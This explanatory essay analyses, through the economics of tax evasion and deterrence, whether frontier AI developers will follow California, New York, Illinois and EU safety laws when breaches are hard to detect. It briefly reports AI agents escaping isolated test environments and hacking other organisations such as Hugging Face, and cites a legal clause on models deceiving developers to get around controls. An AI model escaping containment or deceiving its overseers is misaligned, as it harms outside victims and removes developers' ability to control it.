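# Predicting whether AI developers will comply with safety rules when violations are hard to detect

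## What AI developers must do and who can see whether they do it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed safety duties on them. A developer must assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control, and must tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong. Much of this work happens inside the company, on models that nobody else has used yet. Officials usually have to ask the developer whether it ran a dangerous-capability test properly, or how often a model escaped its test environment.

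Tax agencies have faced this problem for much longer. A self-employed builder knows what customers paid in cash, while the agency knows only what the builder declares. Economists have measured how people behave in that position, and other researchers have studied firms under safety and environmental rules. Their findings give some basis for predicting how far AI developers will comply when violations are hard to detect.

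### The duties in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The policy archive AGORA holds the text as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

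SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds that trigger precautions, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses the level of protection, and its own rules then become binding. It may change the framework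 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also may not retaliate against safety staff who report a danger or a violation to the authorities.

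All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers only death or bodily injury that results from tampering with model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If an episode like that causes no deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, the developer has to report it only if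 it meets the deception clause. Judging whether it does requires knowing what the model did to its developer's monitoring, and the developer holds that information.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A penalty cap is a legal maximum on a fine, and it may be less than what the violator gains. Whether a capped fine can deter violations depends on that gain and on the chance of being caught. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A violator can owe more in total because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. He is seeking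 $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, which is not capped at a fixed amount.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and allows larger fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test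 the model adversarially, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance by other means, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They are also expected to bring in independent external evaluators for new models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

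The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Above €500 million in turnover, the 3 per cent limit applies, so the maximum fine for a large developer rises with its turnover. The Commission can also fine providers just for supplying misleading information or refusing it access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). On 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

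It is disputed how far those powers extend into a laboratory. The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, but by 6 December 2026 it had sent only requests for information. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the legal experts are right, the law with the largest fines does not cover much of the conduct that is hardest to observe.

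New York and Illinois have modelled their laws on SB 53 and use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It cuts the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

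Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States. Developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit begin a year later. Of the four jurisdictions, only California and the EU have safety duties in force in December 2026.

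### Who could notice a breach

These duties differ greatly in how visible a breach would be. Anyone can see a breach of a publicly checkable duty. A breach of a third-party-recorded duty leaves records with someone other than the developer, such as a victim, a customer or an auditor. The authority learns whether a developer has met a self-reported duty only from the developer's own statement.

| Duty | Type | Who outside management could notice a breach |
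|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and reasons for changing it | Publicly checkable | Anyone |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Publicly checkable | Anyone |
| Publish a summary of training content (EU) | Publicly checkable | Anyone |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model (EU) | Third-party-recorded | Those companies |
| Use external evaluators (EU Code of Practice) | Third-party-recorded | The evaluators |
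| Commission a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Third-party-recorded | The auditor |
| Report incidents that harm outsiders | Third-party-recorded | The victims |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Third-party-recorded | The employee concerned |
| Report incidents that stay inside the company | Self-reported | Staff who choose to speak |
| Follow the safety framework in internal testing, security and use | Self-reported | Staff who choose to speak |
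| Assess risks from internal use and summarise them for the state | Self-reported | Staff who choose to speak |
| Make no materially false statement about risk or compliance | Self-reported, where the facts are internal | Staff who choose to speak |

Incident reporting appears twice because who can see whether a developer complies depends on where the damage occurs. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but if the agent had stayed inside OpenAI's network, every record of what it did would have belonged to OpenAI. False statements about safety practices are hard to detect because anyone can read a developer's claims, but checking them requires access to the practices.

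An outside record of an incident helps only if someone compares it with what the developer reported. SB 53 makes this possible by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same mechanism as developers. But the Office of Emergency Services must review only the developers' reports; it "may" review those from the public. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a company attacked by an AI agent cannot look up whether the agent's developer reported the attack. The public will get only an anonymised and aggregated account each year, starting from 1 January 2027.

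### The chance of being caught

The detection probability is the chance that a violation is found. It is the product of two others:

detection probability = chance of being examined × chance that an examination finds the violation

Suppose an authority inspects one developer in five each year, and an inspection uncovers a skipped safety test half the time. The detection probability is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Doubling the number of inspections raises it to 20 per cent, and so does making each inspection twice as likely to uncover a skipped test. If either factor is close to zero, improving the other barely raises the detection probability. A developer's choice depends on its perceived detection probability, which is what it believes the probability to be and may be far from the true figure.

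The four laws affect different factors. In the EU, the power to demand documents and test models should make examinations more likely to find violations, but examinations take staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

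From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an audit every year, which will raise the first factor to nearly one for them. Detection will then depend on what the auditor can find. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer selects and pays the auditor and can restrict note-taking and copying, but it may not tie payment to the result. The audit requirement refers to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, and the wording doesn't make clear how far the audit covers it.

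An authority can audit cases that look suspicious or choose cases at random. Targeted audits find more violations per inspection but provide little information about the cases that nobody suspected. Random audits deter violations and also measure how common they are in the whole group, including those that leave no outward trace. Neither the California nor the Illinois statute provides for random audits, and the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are targeted, since they followed incidents that the companies disclosed.

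California has no routine examination of either kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, made this its first objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, writing that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so would probably catch only fairly egregious cases. It added that a developer could lawfully publish a framework that promises almost nothing, or drop a promise by publishing a new version. It also quoted the expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned before the law passed, which said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move away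 from relying solely on what developers document and report about themselves.

The California legislature justified SB 53's lighter approach in the law's opening findings. It observed that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The law was meant to standardise that reporting and build up evidence about a fast-moving technology without burdening smaller companies, while safety would continue to depend in part on developers "taking due care". This is a reasonable first step, since a legislature can hardly prescribe good practice before it knows what that looks like. But most of the evidence comes from the regulated companies. If a year passes with no incident reports, the state cannot tell from that alone whether there were no incidents or companies failed to report them.

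### Three reasons to comply, and the comparison with tax

A developer might obey a rule it could break unseen for three reasons. The first is deterrence, in which developers comply because they expect to be penalized if caught. Deterrence weakens as the probability of detection or the penalty falls. The second is third-party reporting, in which an outsider with its own records gives the authority facts to check against what the regulated party says. People then comply because they know that a false statement will not match. The third is norm-based compliance, which comes from conscience, professional standards, reciprocity or concern for reputation among peers rather than fear of a penalty. If deterrence matters most, compliance with the self-reported duties should be poor wherever developers gain by cutting corners. If third-party reporting matters most, compliance should improve when auditors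 or suppliers begin reporting to the state, even if fines don't change. If norms are strong, compliance should stay fairly high under SB 53 as it stands.

Researchers can use tax to tell these explanations apart. Employers report wages to the tax agency, but often nobody except the trader reports a trader's cash takings, so researchers can compare third-party reporting with self-reporting in the same tax system. Agencies have also audited randomly chosen taxpayers and sent randomly chosen groups letters that warn of an audit or appeal to conscience. Nobody has run comparable experiments on AI developers.

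Compliance with AI safety rules differs from tax compliance in several ways. A tax agency can estimate average compliance across millions of taxpayers, but there are so few frontier developers that one company's conduct can dominate any statistic. Undeclared income can be measured in money, whereas honest experts can disagree about whether a developer complied with its own framework, so an examiner may have all the documents and still be unable to establish a violation. Tax penalties commonly grow with the amount evaded, while those in the American AI laws are capped at a fixed sum. Secrets are also harder to keep in a laboratory than for a taxpayer filing alone, because many employees know which tests were run, and some of them took the job because they worry about the risks.

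## Economic theory of rule-breaking when detection is unlikely

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a gamble, in which the violator weighs a gain against the chance of a penalty. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave this idea its standard form. People commit an offence, in this account, if they expect more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. The expected value of the offence is

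expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the gain from the offence, f is the penalty converted into money, and U is the value that the person attaches to each outcome. For an AI developer, p is the perceived detection probability, provided that a penalty follows every detection.

In Becker's model, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. The model includes a catch-all variable for other influences, such as a person's lawful income and any "law-abidingness" that comes from education. This variable can also include norm-based compliance, but the model provides no way to measure its strength.

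Someone indifferent to risk considers only the expected fine, p multiplied by f, so a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine deters them as well as a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million fine. Catching offenders takes police and court time, while a fine only transfers money. A government could therefore save money without any increase in crime by repeatedly halving the probability and doubling the fine, until it hardly caught anyone. That would suit an AI regulator with few inspectors. But the argument depends on how people feel about risk. Those who dislike it respond more to a larger fine, and those who enjoy it respond more to a higher probability. Becker cited studies of serious crime in US states in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect.

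### Why the simple model predicts too much tax evasion

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to tax evasion, in a model that the economist Matthew Rablen regards as essentially a special case of Becker's. A taxpayer decides how much income to hide. Hidden income goes untaxed unless an audit finds it, in which case the taxpayer pays a penalty rate π on it instead of the lower ordinary tax rate t. Hiding a dollar pays on average as long as p × π is less than t, where p is the probability of detection. With a tax rate of 40 per cent and a penalty rate of 60 per cent, a taxpayer indifferent to risk hides income unless the probability of detection exceeds 67 per cent. If the tax rate rises to 50 per cent and the penalty rate stays the same, the threshold rises to 83 per cent.

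Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that tax codes often charge a percentage of the evaded tax, and not of the hidden income. A taxpayer who gets caught then repays the tax plus a fraction θ of it, and hiding income pays when

p × (1 + θ) < 1

The tax rate has dropped out because raising it increases the gain and the penalty in the same proportion. Higher taxes then affect evasion only by making people poorer, and poorer people usually take fewer risks with their money. Yitzhaki's version therefore predicts that higher taxes reduce evasion, which most of the evidence contradicts. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007), in *Optimal income taxation in the presence of tax evasion*, note that it also implies evasion would be lowest at a tax rate of 100 per cent.

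The correction still matters for AI rules because it shows how much deterrence depends on what the penalty scales with. A penalty tied to the developer's gain from a violation rises with that gain, but California's cap is fixed, so it deters less as AI products become more profitable. The EU's maximum is based on turnover, which is only loosely related to what a developer gains from a particular violation.

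Both versions predict far more evasion than tax agencies find. If the detection probability is 2 per cent and the penalty rate θ is 20 per cent, each dollar of tax evaded yields 97.6 cents on average after penalties. Anyone indifferent to risk would evade as much as possible, and ordinary caution can't explain why people don't. If a taxpayer owes 30 per cent of income in tax and evades only a tenth of that tax, the formula economists most often use for attitudes to risk implies a risk-aversion coefficient of about 109. Economists normally assume values in single digits. Dhami and al-Nowaihi put the model's error at a factor of about 100, given actual penalties and detection probabilities.

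One model of tax evasion replaces expected utility with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. The model predicts roughly the right amount of evasion, and also predicts that higher taxes increase it. If AI developers' executives think this way, a small chance of a large fine could deter them more than its expected value suggests. But a company with lawyers and a compliance department may weigh the odds more dispassionately than a household, so it would be risky to count on this.

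### Detection that rises with the amount hidden

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven and co-authors (2011) kept the assumption that taxpayers weigh the expected gains and losses from evasion, but questioned using the 2 per cent audit rate as the probability of detection. An audit rate is an average over taxpayers, so it is a poor guide to the chance of getting away with hiding a particular kind of income. Their model, built to interpret an audit experiment in Denmark, lets the detection probability depend on the amount hidden, e.

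The taxpayer saves t × e in tax and, with probability p(e), must repay it along with the penalty. The expected gain is

t × e × [1 − p(e) × (1 + θ)]

Hiding one more dollar has two costs. The taxpayer may lose that dollar's tax saving, and the extra dollar also raises the chance of losing everything gained from the dollars already hidden. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to its expected cost gives the point at which the taxpayer stops:

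p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1

Here p is the detection probability at that point, θ is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, and ε is the elasticity of p with respect to the amount evaded. For example, if hiding 1 per cent more raises p by 20 per cent of its current level, ε is 20.

With θ at 0.2 and ε at zero, the formula gives p = 1/1.2, so the probability of detection must reach about 83 per cent before evasion stops being profitable. With the same penalty but ε at 20, it gives p = 1/(1.2 × 21), or about 4 per cent. A low probability of detection can therefore stop further evasion if that probability would rise steeply with more evasion.

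Third-party reporting produces such a rise. Consider someone with $95,000 in wages, which the employer reports to the tax agency, and $5,000 in cash earnings, which nobody reports. The taxpayer hides the cash first, and the probability of detection stays at around 4 per cent as long as only cash is hidden. To hide more than $5,000, the taxpayer must understate the wages, and the agency's computers will detect that the return doesn't match the employer's report. The probability then climbs quickly towards 100 per cent and levels off, forming an S-shaped curve when plotted against the amount hidden.

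At a tax rate of 40 per cent, hiding the $5,000 in cash saves $2,000 in tax. The expected repayment and penalty come to $96, which leaves a net gain of $1,904. If hiding another $250, this time from recorded income, doubles the detection probability to 8 per cent, the tax saving rises to $2,100 but the expected cost rises to about $202, so the net gain falls slightly, to $1,898. Even a taxpayer with no conscience would therefore hide only the cash and declare all the recorded income, which is 95 per cent of the total.

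By the same logic, an AI developer that cares only about expected penalties will publish its framework, report the incidents that victims already know about, and cut corners on internal testing whenever that saves money. A high overall compliance rate would be little evidence that developers were meeting their self-reported duties, just as the 95 per cent is no evidence about the cash. Penalties could deter violations of those duties if small violations tended to expose larger ones, or if someone outside the company began keeping records of compliance.

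### The break-even fine for a developer

Tax evaders hand back the tax when they get caught. A developer that skipped a month of testing to release a model early has usually won its customers by the time an authority finds out, and a fine doesn't return them to a competitor. Because the developer keeps the gain either way, complying pays only if

p × penalty ≥ gain

Suppose breaking a rule gains a developer $10 million. A fine capped at $1 million cannot deter the violation, because the developer comes out $9 million ahead even if detection is certain. The EU's limit of 3 per cent of turnover allows a fine of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which is enough to deter the violation if the probability of detection exceeds 10/600, or about 1.7 per cent.

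These figures assume the maximum fine for one violation. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of its maximum, the threshold would rise to 17 per cent. Delay also raises the threshold. A company that discounts future money at 20 per cent a year would value a $600 million fine due in five years at about $241 million, which puts the threshold at 4.1 per cent. The American cap applies to each violation, so a court that counted 50 violations in one episode could impose $50 million, and a detection probability of 20 per cent would then be enough to deter the company. Fining each violation separately also gives the developer a reason to stop early. Under a single fixed fine, a company that has already broken the rule risks no extra penalty by breaking it further, unless larger violations are easier to find.

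Fines are only part of what a developer stands to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reputational loss in a worked example about India's data protection law. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion. If the combined probability of a breach and a sanction is 15 per cent, the expected cost of ignoring the law is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Compliance would pay at any probability above 2.9 per cent, and the book concludes that weak detection would hold compliance back more than small fines would. Without the reputational loss, the threshold would be 4 per cent, so reputation changes little where the fine is already large. Where the law caps the fine at $1 million, nearly all of the deterrence comes from reputation. But customers and investors can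 react only to violations they hear about, and they may never hear about a settlement or a confidential report.

A court or regulator can also order the developer to undo the violation. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this for companies that must remove particular people's data from a trained model. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and must also complete the removal, and so loses whatever performance it had kept by doing the job badly. This restores the feature that makes tax penalties work, since the violator no longer keeps the gain. The condition becomes

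p × (fine + gain) ≥ gain

An order of this kind can deter violations under a $1 million cap, but only if the probability of detection is at least 91 per cent. An injunction that stops sales can cost the developer far more than the violation earned. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in about $384 million a week, so even a one-week halt would be a more serious threat than any fine under SB 53. Courts are reluctant to order such a halt, so a developer will discount the threat.

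Liability to victims doesn't depend on inspections, but it applies only if harm occurs and someone traces it to the developer. If skipping a test creates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the developer must pay for $1 billion in damage, the expected cost is $1 million. That is too little to outweigh a $10 million gain, whereas a one-in-a-hundred chance would equal it. Liability can therefore be a weak deterrent against violations that rarely cause harm, even if the harm would be enormous.

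Competition mainly raises the gain from breaking a rule. If a month's delay would lose a large customer to a rival, early release might be worth $100 million. The table shows how each change affects the detection probability above which complying is more profitable than breaking the rule.

| Situation | Threshold with a $1 million fine | Threshold with a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of $10 million, fine only | Cannot deter | 1.7% |
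| With a reputational loss of $100 million | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| With an order that removes the whole gain | 91% | 1.6% |
| With a one-week halt to all sales | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| With expected liability of $1 million | Cannot deter | 1.5% |
| Competition raises the gain to $100 million, fine only | Cannot deter | 17% |

Competition can also make a developer's compliance depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose early release is worth $10 million if rivals test properly, but $100 million if they don't, because a careful company would then fall behind. With a $600 million fine and a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $30 million, so each developer does what it expects the others to do. The same law can produce nearly full compliance or almost none, and a visible early case against one company could push the industry toward either outcome.

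### Why a larger fine may not deter more

Higher fines can make up for a low probability of detection only up to the amount a violator can pay. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) showed that differences in wealth also weaken the case for imposing the highest possible fine on those who could pay it. An authority has to inspect fairly often to deter poorer offenders, whom it cannot fine heavily. At that inspection rate, fining rich offenders everything they have would deter them even from conduct whose benefits exceed its harm. For a frontier developer with a turnover of $600 million, the EU's 3 per cent fine comes to $18 million, so deterring a violation that would gain it $10 million takes a detection probability of about 56 per cent. An inspection rate designed around the largest companies would barely deter this one.

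Officials and judges may also hesitate to impose a fine that looks out of proportion to the offence. If they impose a $100 million fine in 60 per cent of proven cases but a $600 million fine in only 5 per cent, the smaller fine has an expected cost of $60 million per proven case and the larger one $30 million. The p in the formula therefore has to include the probability that a proven violation is fined.

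Mistakes weaken deterrence further. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider an examiner who clears a guilty party with probability q0 and condemns an innocent one with probability q1. A violator then expects to pay p × (1 − q0) × fine. Someone who obeys also expects to pay something, namely p × q1 × fine. Only the difference between the two deters:

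p × fine × (1 − q0 − q1)

If an examiner of AI safety tests misses 30 per cent of violations and wrongly reports violations at 20 per cent of compliant companies, half of the deterrent effect disappears. With the $600 million fine, the threshold doubles to 3.3 per cent, and at that rate a compliant developer still faces an expected fine of $4 million. If experts judged whether a company followed its framework no better than a coin toss, the error rates q0 and q1 would add up to one and no fine could deter violations, however large. Vague safety frameworks are therefore a problem for enforcement as well as for safety. An authority can improve deterrence without more inspections by requiring commitments precise enough to check.

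These calculations take the inspection rate as given, but in practice an agency decides how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the agency the equivalent of $1 million and catching a violation is worth $20 million to it. The agency has reason to inspect only if it thinks the chance of a violation is at least 5 per cent. A developer with a $10 million gain and a possible fine of $100 million has reason to violate only if the chance of inspection is below 10 per cent. In equilibrium, the developer violates 5 per cent of the time and the agency inspects 10 per cent of the time. If the legislature raises the fine to $600 million, the inspection rate falls to 1.7 per cent and the violation rate stays at 5 per cent.

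Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses a similar game to train one AI model to check another, cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts. Offenders also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts, so larger fines probably still help somewhat. Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, found a related result for tax. When a taxpayer tries to conceal income and the agency tries to detect it, the agency's expected revenue after costs depends on neither the size of the fine nor the efficiency of its audits.

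In the inspection game, violations become rarer when inspections get cheaper or when the agency has more to gain from catching someone. A legal right to see internal documents would make inspections cheaper. A legislature can also escape the paradox by fixing the frequency of inspections in advance, as Illinois has done with its yearly audit. However, the auditor still chooses how hard to look, and may make little effort if it expects to find nothing.

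### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

An authority that can't look everywhere can try to get violators to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell worked out what this requires. A violator who stays silent expects to pay p × fine. A violator who confesses pays a reduced penalty r for certain. Confessing is worthwhile if

r ≤ p × fine

The authority does best to set the fine for developers that report themselves, r, equal to the probability of detection, p, times the full fine, or very slightly below that. If the probability of detection is 10 per cent and the full fine is $600 million, a developer that reports itself should pay $60 million. Breaking the rule then costs the developer $60 million on average whether or not it confesses, so the discount doesn't encourage violations. A full amnesty would encourage them, because a developer could break the rule, report itself and pay nothing.

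When violators report themselves, the authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate them. Companies that dislike uncertainty also benefit, since they swap a small chance of a huge fine for a predictable one. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can limit the damage, as when a firm reports a toxic spill in time to contain it. Early reports could also reduce the harm from stolen model weights or an AI agent loose on other people's servers.

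When detection is unlikely, the penalty reduction for developers that report has to be steep. Suppose a developer breaks its own safety framework, causing an incident that it must report under SB 53. If it reports the incident, the Attorney General may learn of the first violation and seek $1 million. If it doesn't, it commits a second violation, but with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty for both is only $200,000. Silence is cheaper unless the penalty for a developer that reports falls to $200,000 or less. Publicity can also deter reporting, and California reduces this deterrent by keeping incident reports confidential.

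Self-reporting works only alongside a real chance of detection. If the probability of detection, p, is zero, no one would volunteer to pay any penalty. In the version of the model with several kinds of offence, Kaplow and Shavell find that the authority should most often examine those who report no violation. This supports auditing developers that have filed no incident reports, whereas an agency that investigates only after a disclosure gives closer scrutiny to the companies that reported violations.

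Kaplow and Shavell offer several reasons why people often fail to report themselves. The discount may be too small, or the violator may underestimate the probability of detection or not realise that a violation has occurred. Some violators also know that their own chance of detection is unusually low, a reason especially relevant to AI developers. A discount based on an average p of 10 per cent will persuade companies whose incidents have outside victims to report, since they expect to be discovered anyway. A company whose incident never left its own network might put p at 1 per cent, and would report only if the penalty for doing so were at most $6 million, compared with $60 million for the average company. An authority relying on self-reports would then mostly receive reports of incidents it was likely to discover without them.

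### When weak rules make AI less safe

A rule can have the wrong effect even when everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add more. Safety raises revenue, which the two companies share, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

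A minimum safety requirement can reduce safety. Suppose the companies split the revenue evenly and the model's revenue and cost parameters all equal one. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this minimum whatever the developer does, so it invests nothing. The specialist does all the work and stops at 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. It barely breaks even, while the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 would cut it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety in this way whenever costs take the form they assume and both companies receive part of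 the revenue.

Regulating both companies can raise both safety and profits. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so until the law required it. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. In simulations where companies invest in both safety and performance, Laufer and colleagues again found examples of regulation backfiring. In one with three specialists, regulating only the specialists lowered safety in two of the three fields, while regulating only the developer raised it slightly in all three.

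The model assumes penalties so strict that no company falls below any minimum. In effect, it assumes that every violation is detected and that the penalty always exceeds the gain. That is a reasonable approximation for a medical product that outsiders can test, but a poor one for a developer's internal safety work.

If the developer could secretly ignore its minimum, the rule for both companies would in practice bind only the specialist. In the example with minimums of 0.5 and 1, the developer would cut its contribution to about 0.29. The finished product would still reach 1, but the specialist would pay for the difference and make no profit. If the specialist's minimum were weak, safety could fall below its unregulated level. When a developer uses a model only inside the company, no specialist makes up the shortfall.

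## Randomised tax audits and audit warnings

In 2007 and 2008, Denmark's tax agency ran an experiment with 42,784 taxpayers that measured how much income people hide and how they respond to audits and warnings. Kleven and colleagues built their model of a rising detection probability to explain the results.

### The Danish experiment

The agency drew a representative sample of individual taxpayers, split it at random, and thoroughly audited only one half. Taxpayers did not know about the audits when they filed, so the errors auditors found reflect behaviour under ordinary enforcement. The following year, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves. It told some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that the chance was 50 per cent. The remaining employees received no letter. Comparing audited with unaudited people gives the effect of a past audit,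 and comparing employees by the letter they received, if any, gives the effect of a warning.

Taxpayers had left out 0.23 per cent of positive income reported by third parties and 17.1 per cent of self-reported positive income. The rate was about 74 times as high where the agency had no outside record. Overall evasion was low because third parties report some 95 per cent of Danish income. According to the NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of an early version of the study, the other 5 per cent accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion that auditors detected.

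Kleven and colleagues also give a much higher figure, 41.6 per cent of net self-reported income, which may exaggerate the problem because net income is calculated after subtracting losses and deductions. Someone with 100,000 kroner of self-reported earnings and 60,000 kroner of losses has a net income of 40,000 kroner. If that person hides 17,000 kroner, the evasion rate is 17 per cent of positive income but 42.5 per cent of net income. Accounts of the experiment also disagree because the 2010 working paper put the evasion rate for self-reported income at 37 per cent.

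The economists also used the Danish tax schedule to examine whether people cheat more when they gain more from it. The tax on an extra krone of income jumped from 49 to 62 per cent at one point in the schedule, and many taxpayers reported incomes right at that point. The audits showed that most of them had not evaded tax. A higher tax rate increased evasion of self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with lawful avoidance. AI developers also have a lawful alternative, since California lets them rewrite a safety framework that has become expensive to follow. Stronger competition might therefore lead developers to weaken their frameworks before they resort to violating them secretly.

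People whom the agency had audited declared more self-reported income on their next return than people it had not audited. Their third-party-reported income did not change, because it contained almost nothing to correct. The warning letters had a similar pattern of effects, and the letter announcing a certain audit raised self-reported income more than the letter giving a 50 per cent chance. Danish employees therefore responded to the perceived probability of detection. But both probabilities were far higher than taxpayers normally face, and employees have little unrecorded income to adjust. The agency did not send the letters to self-employed people, who had more income they could hide.

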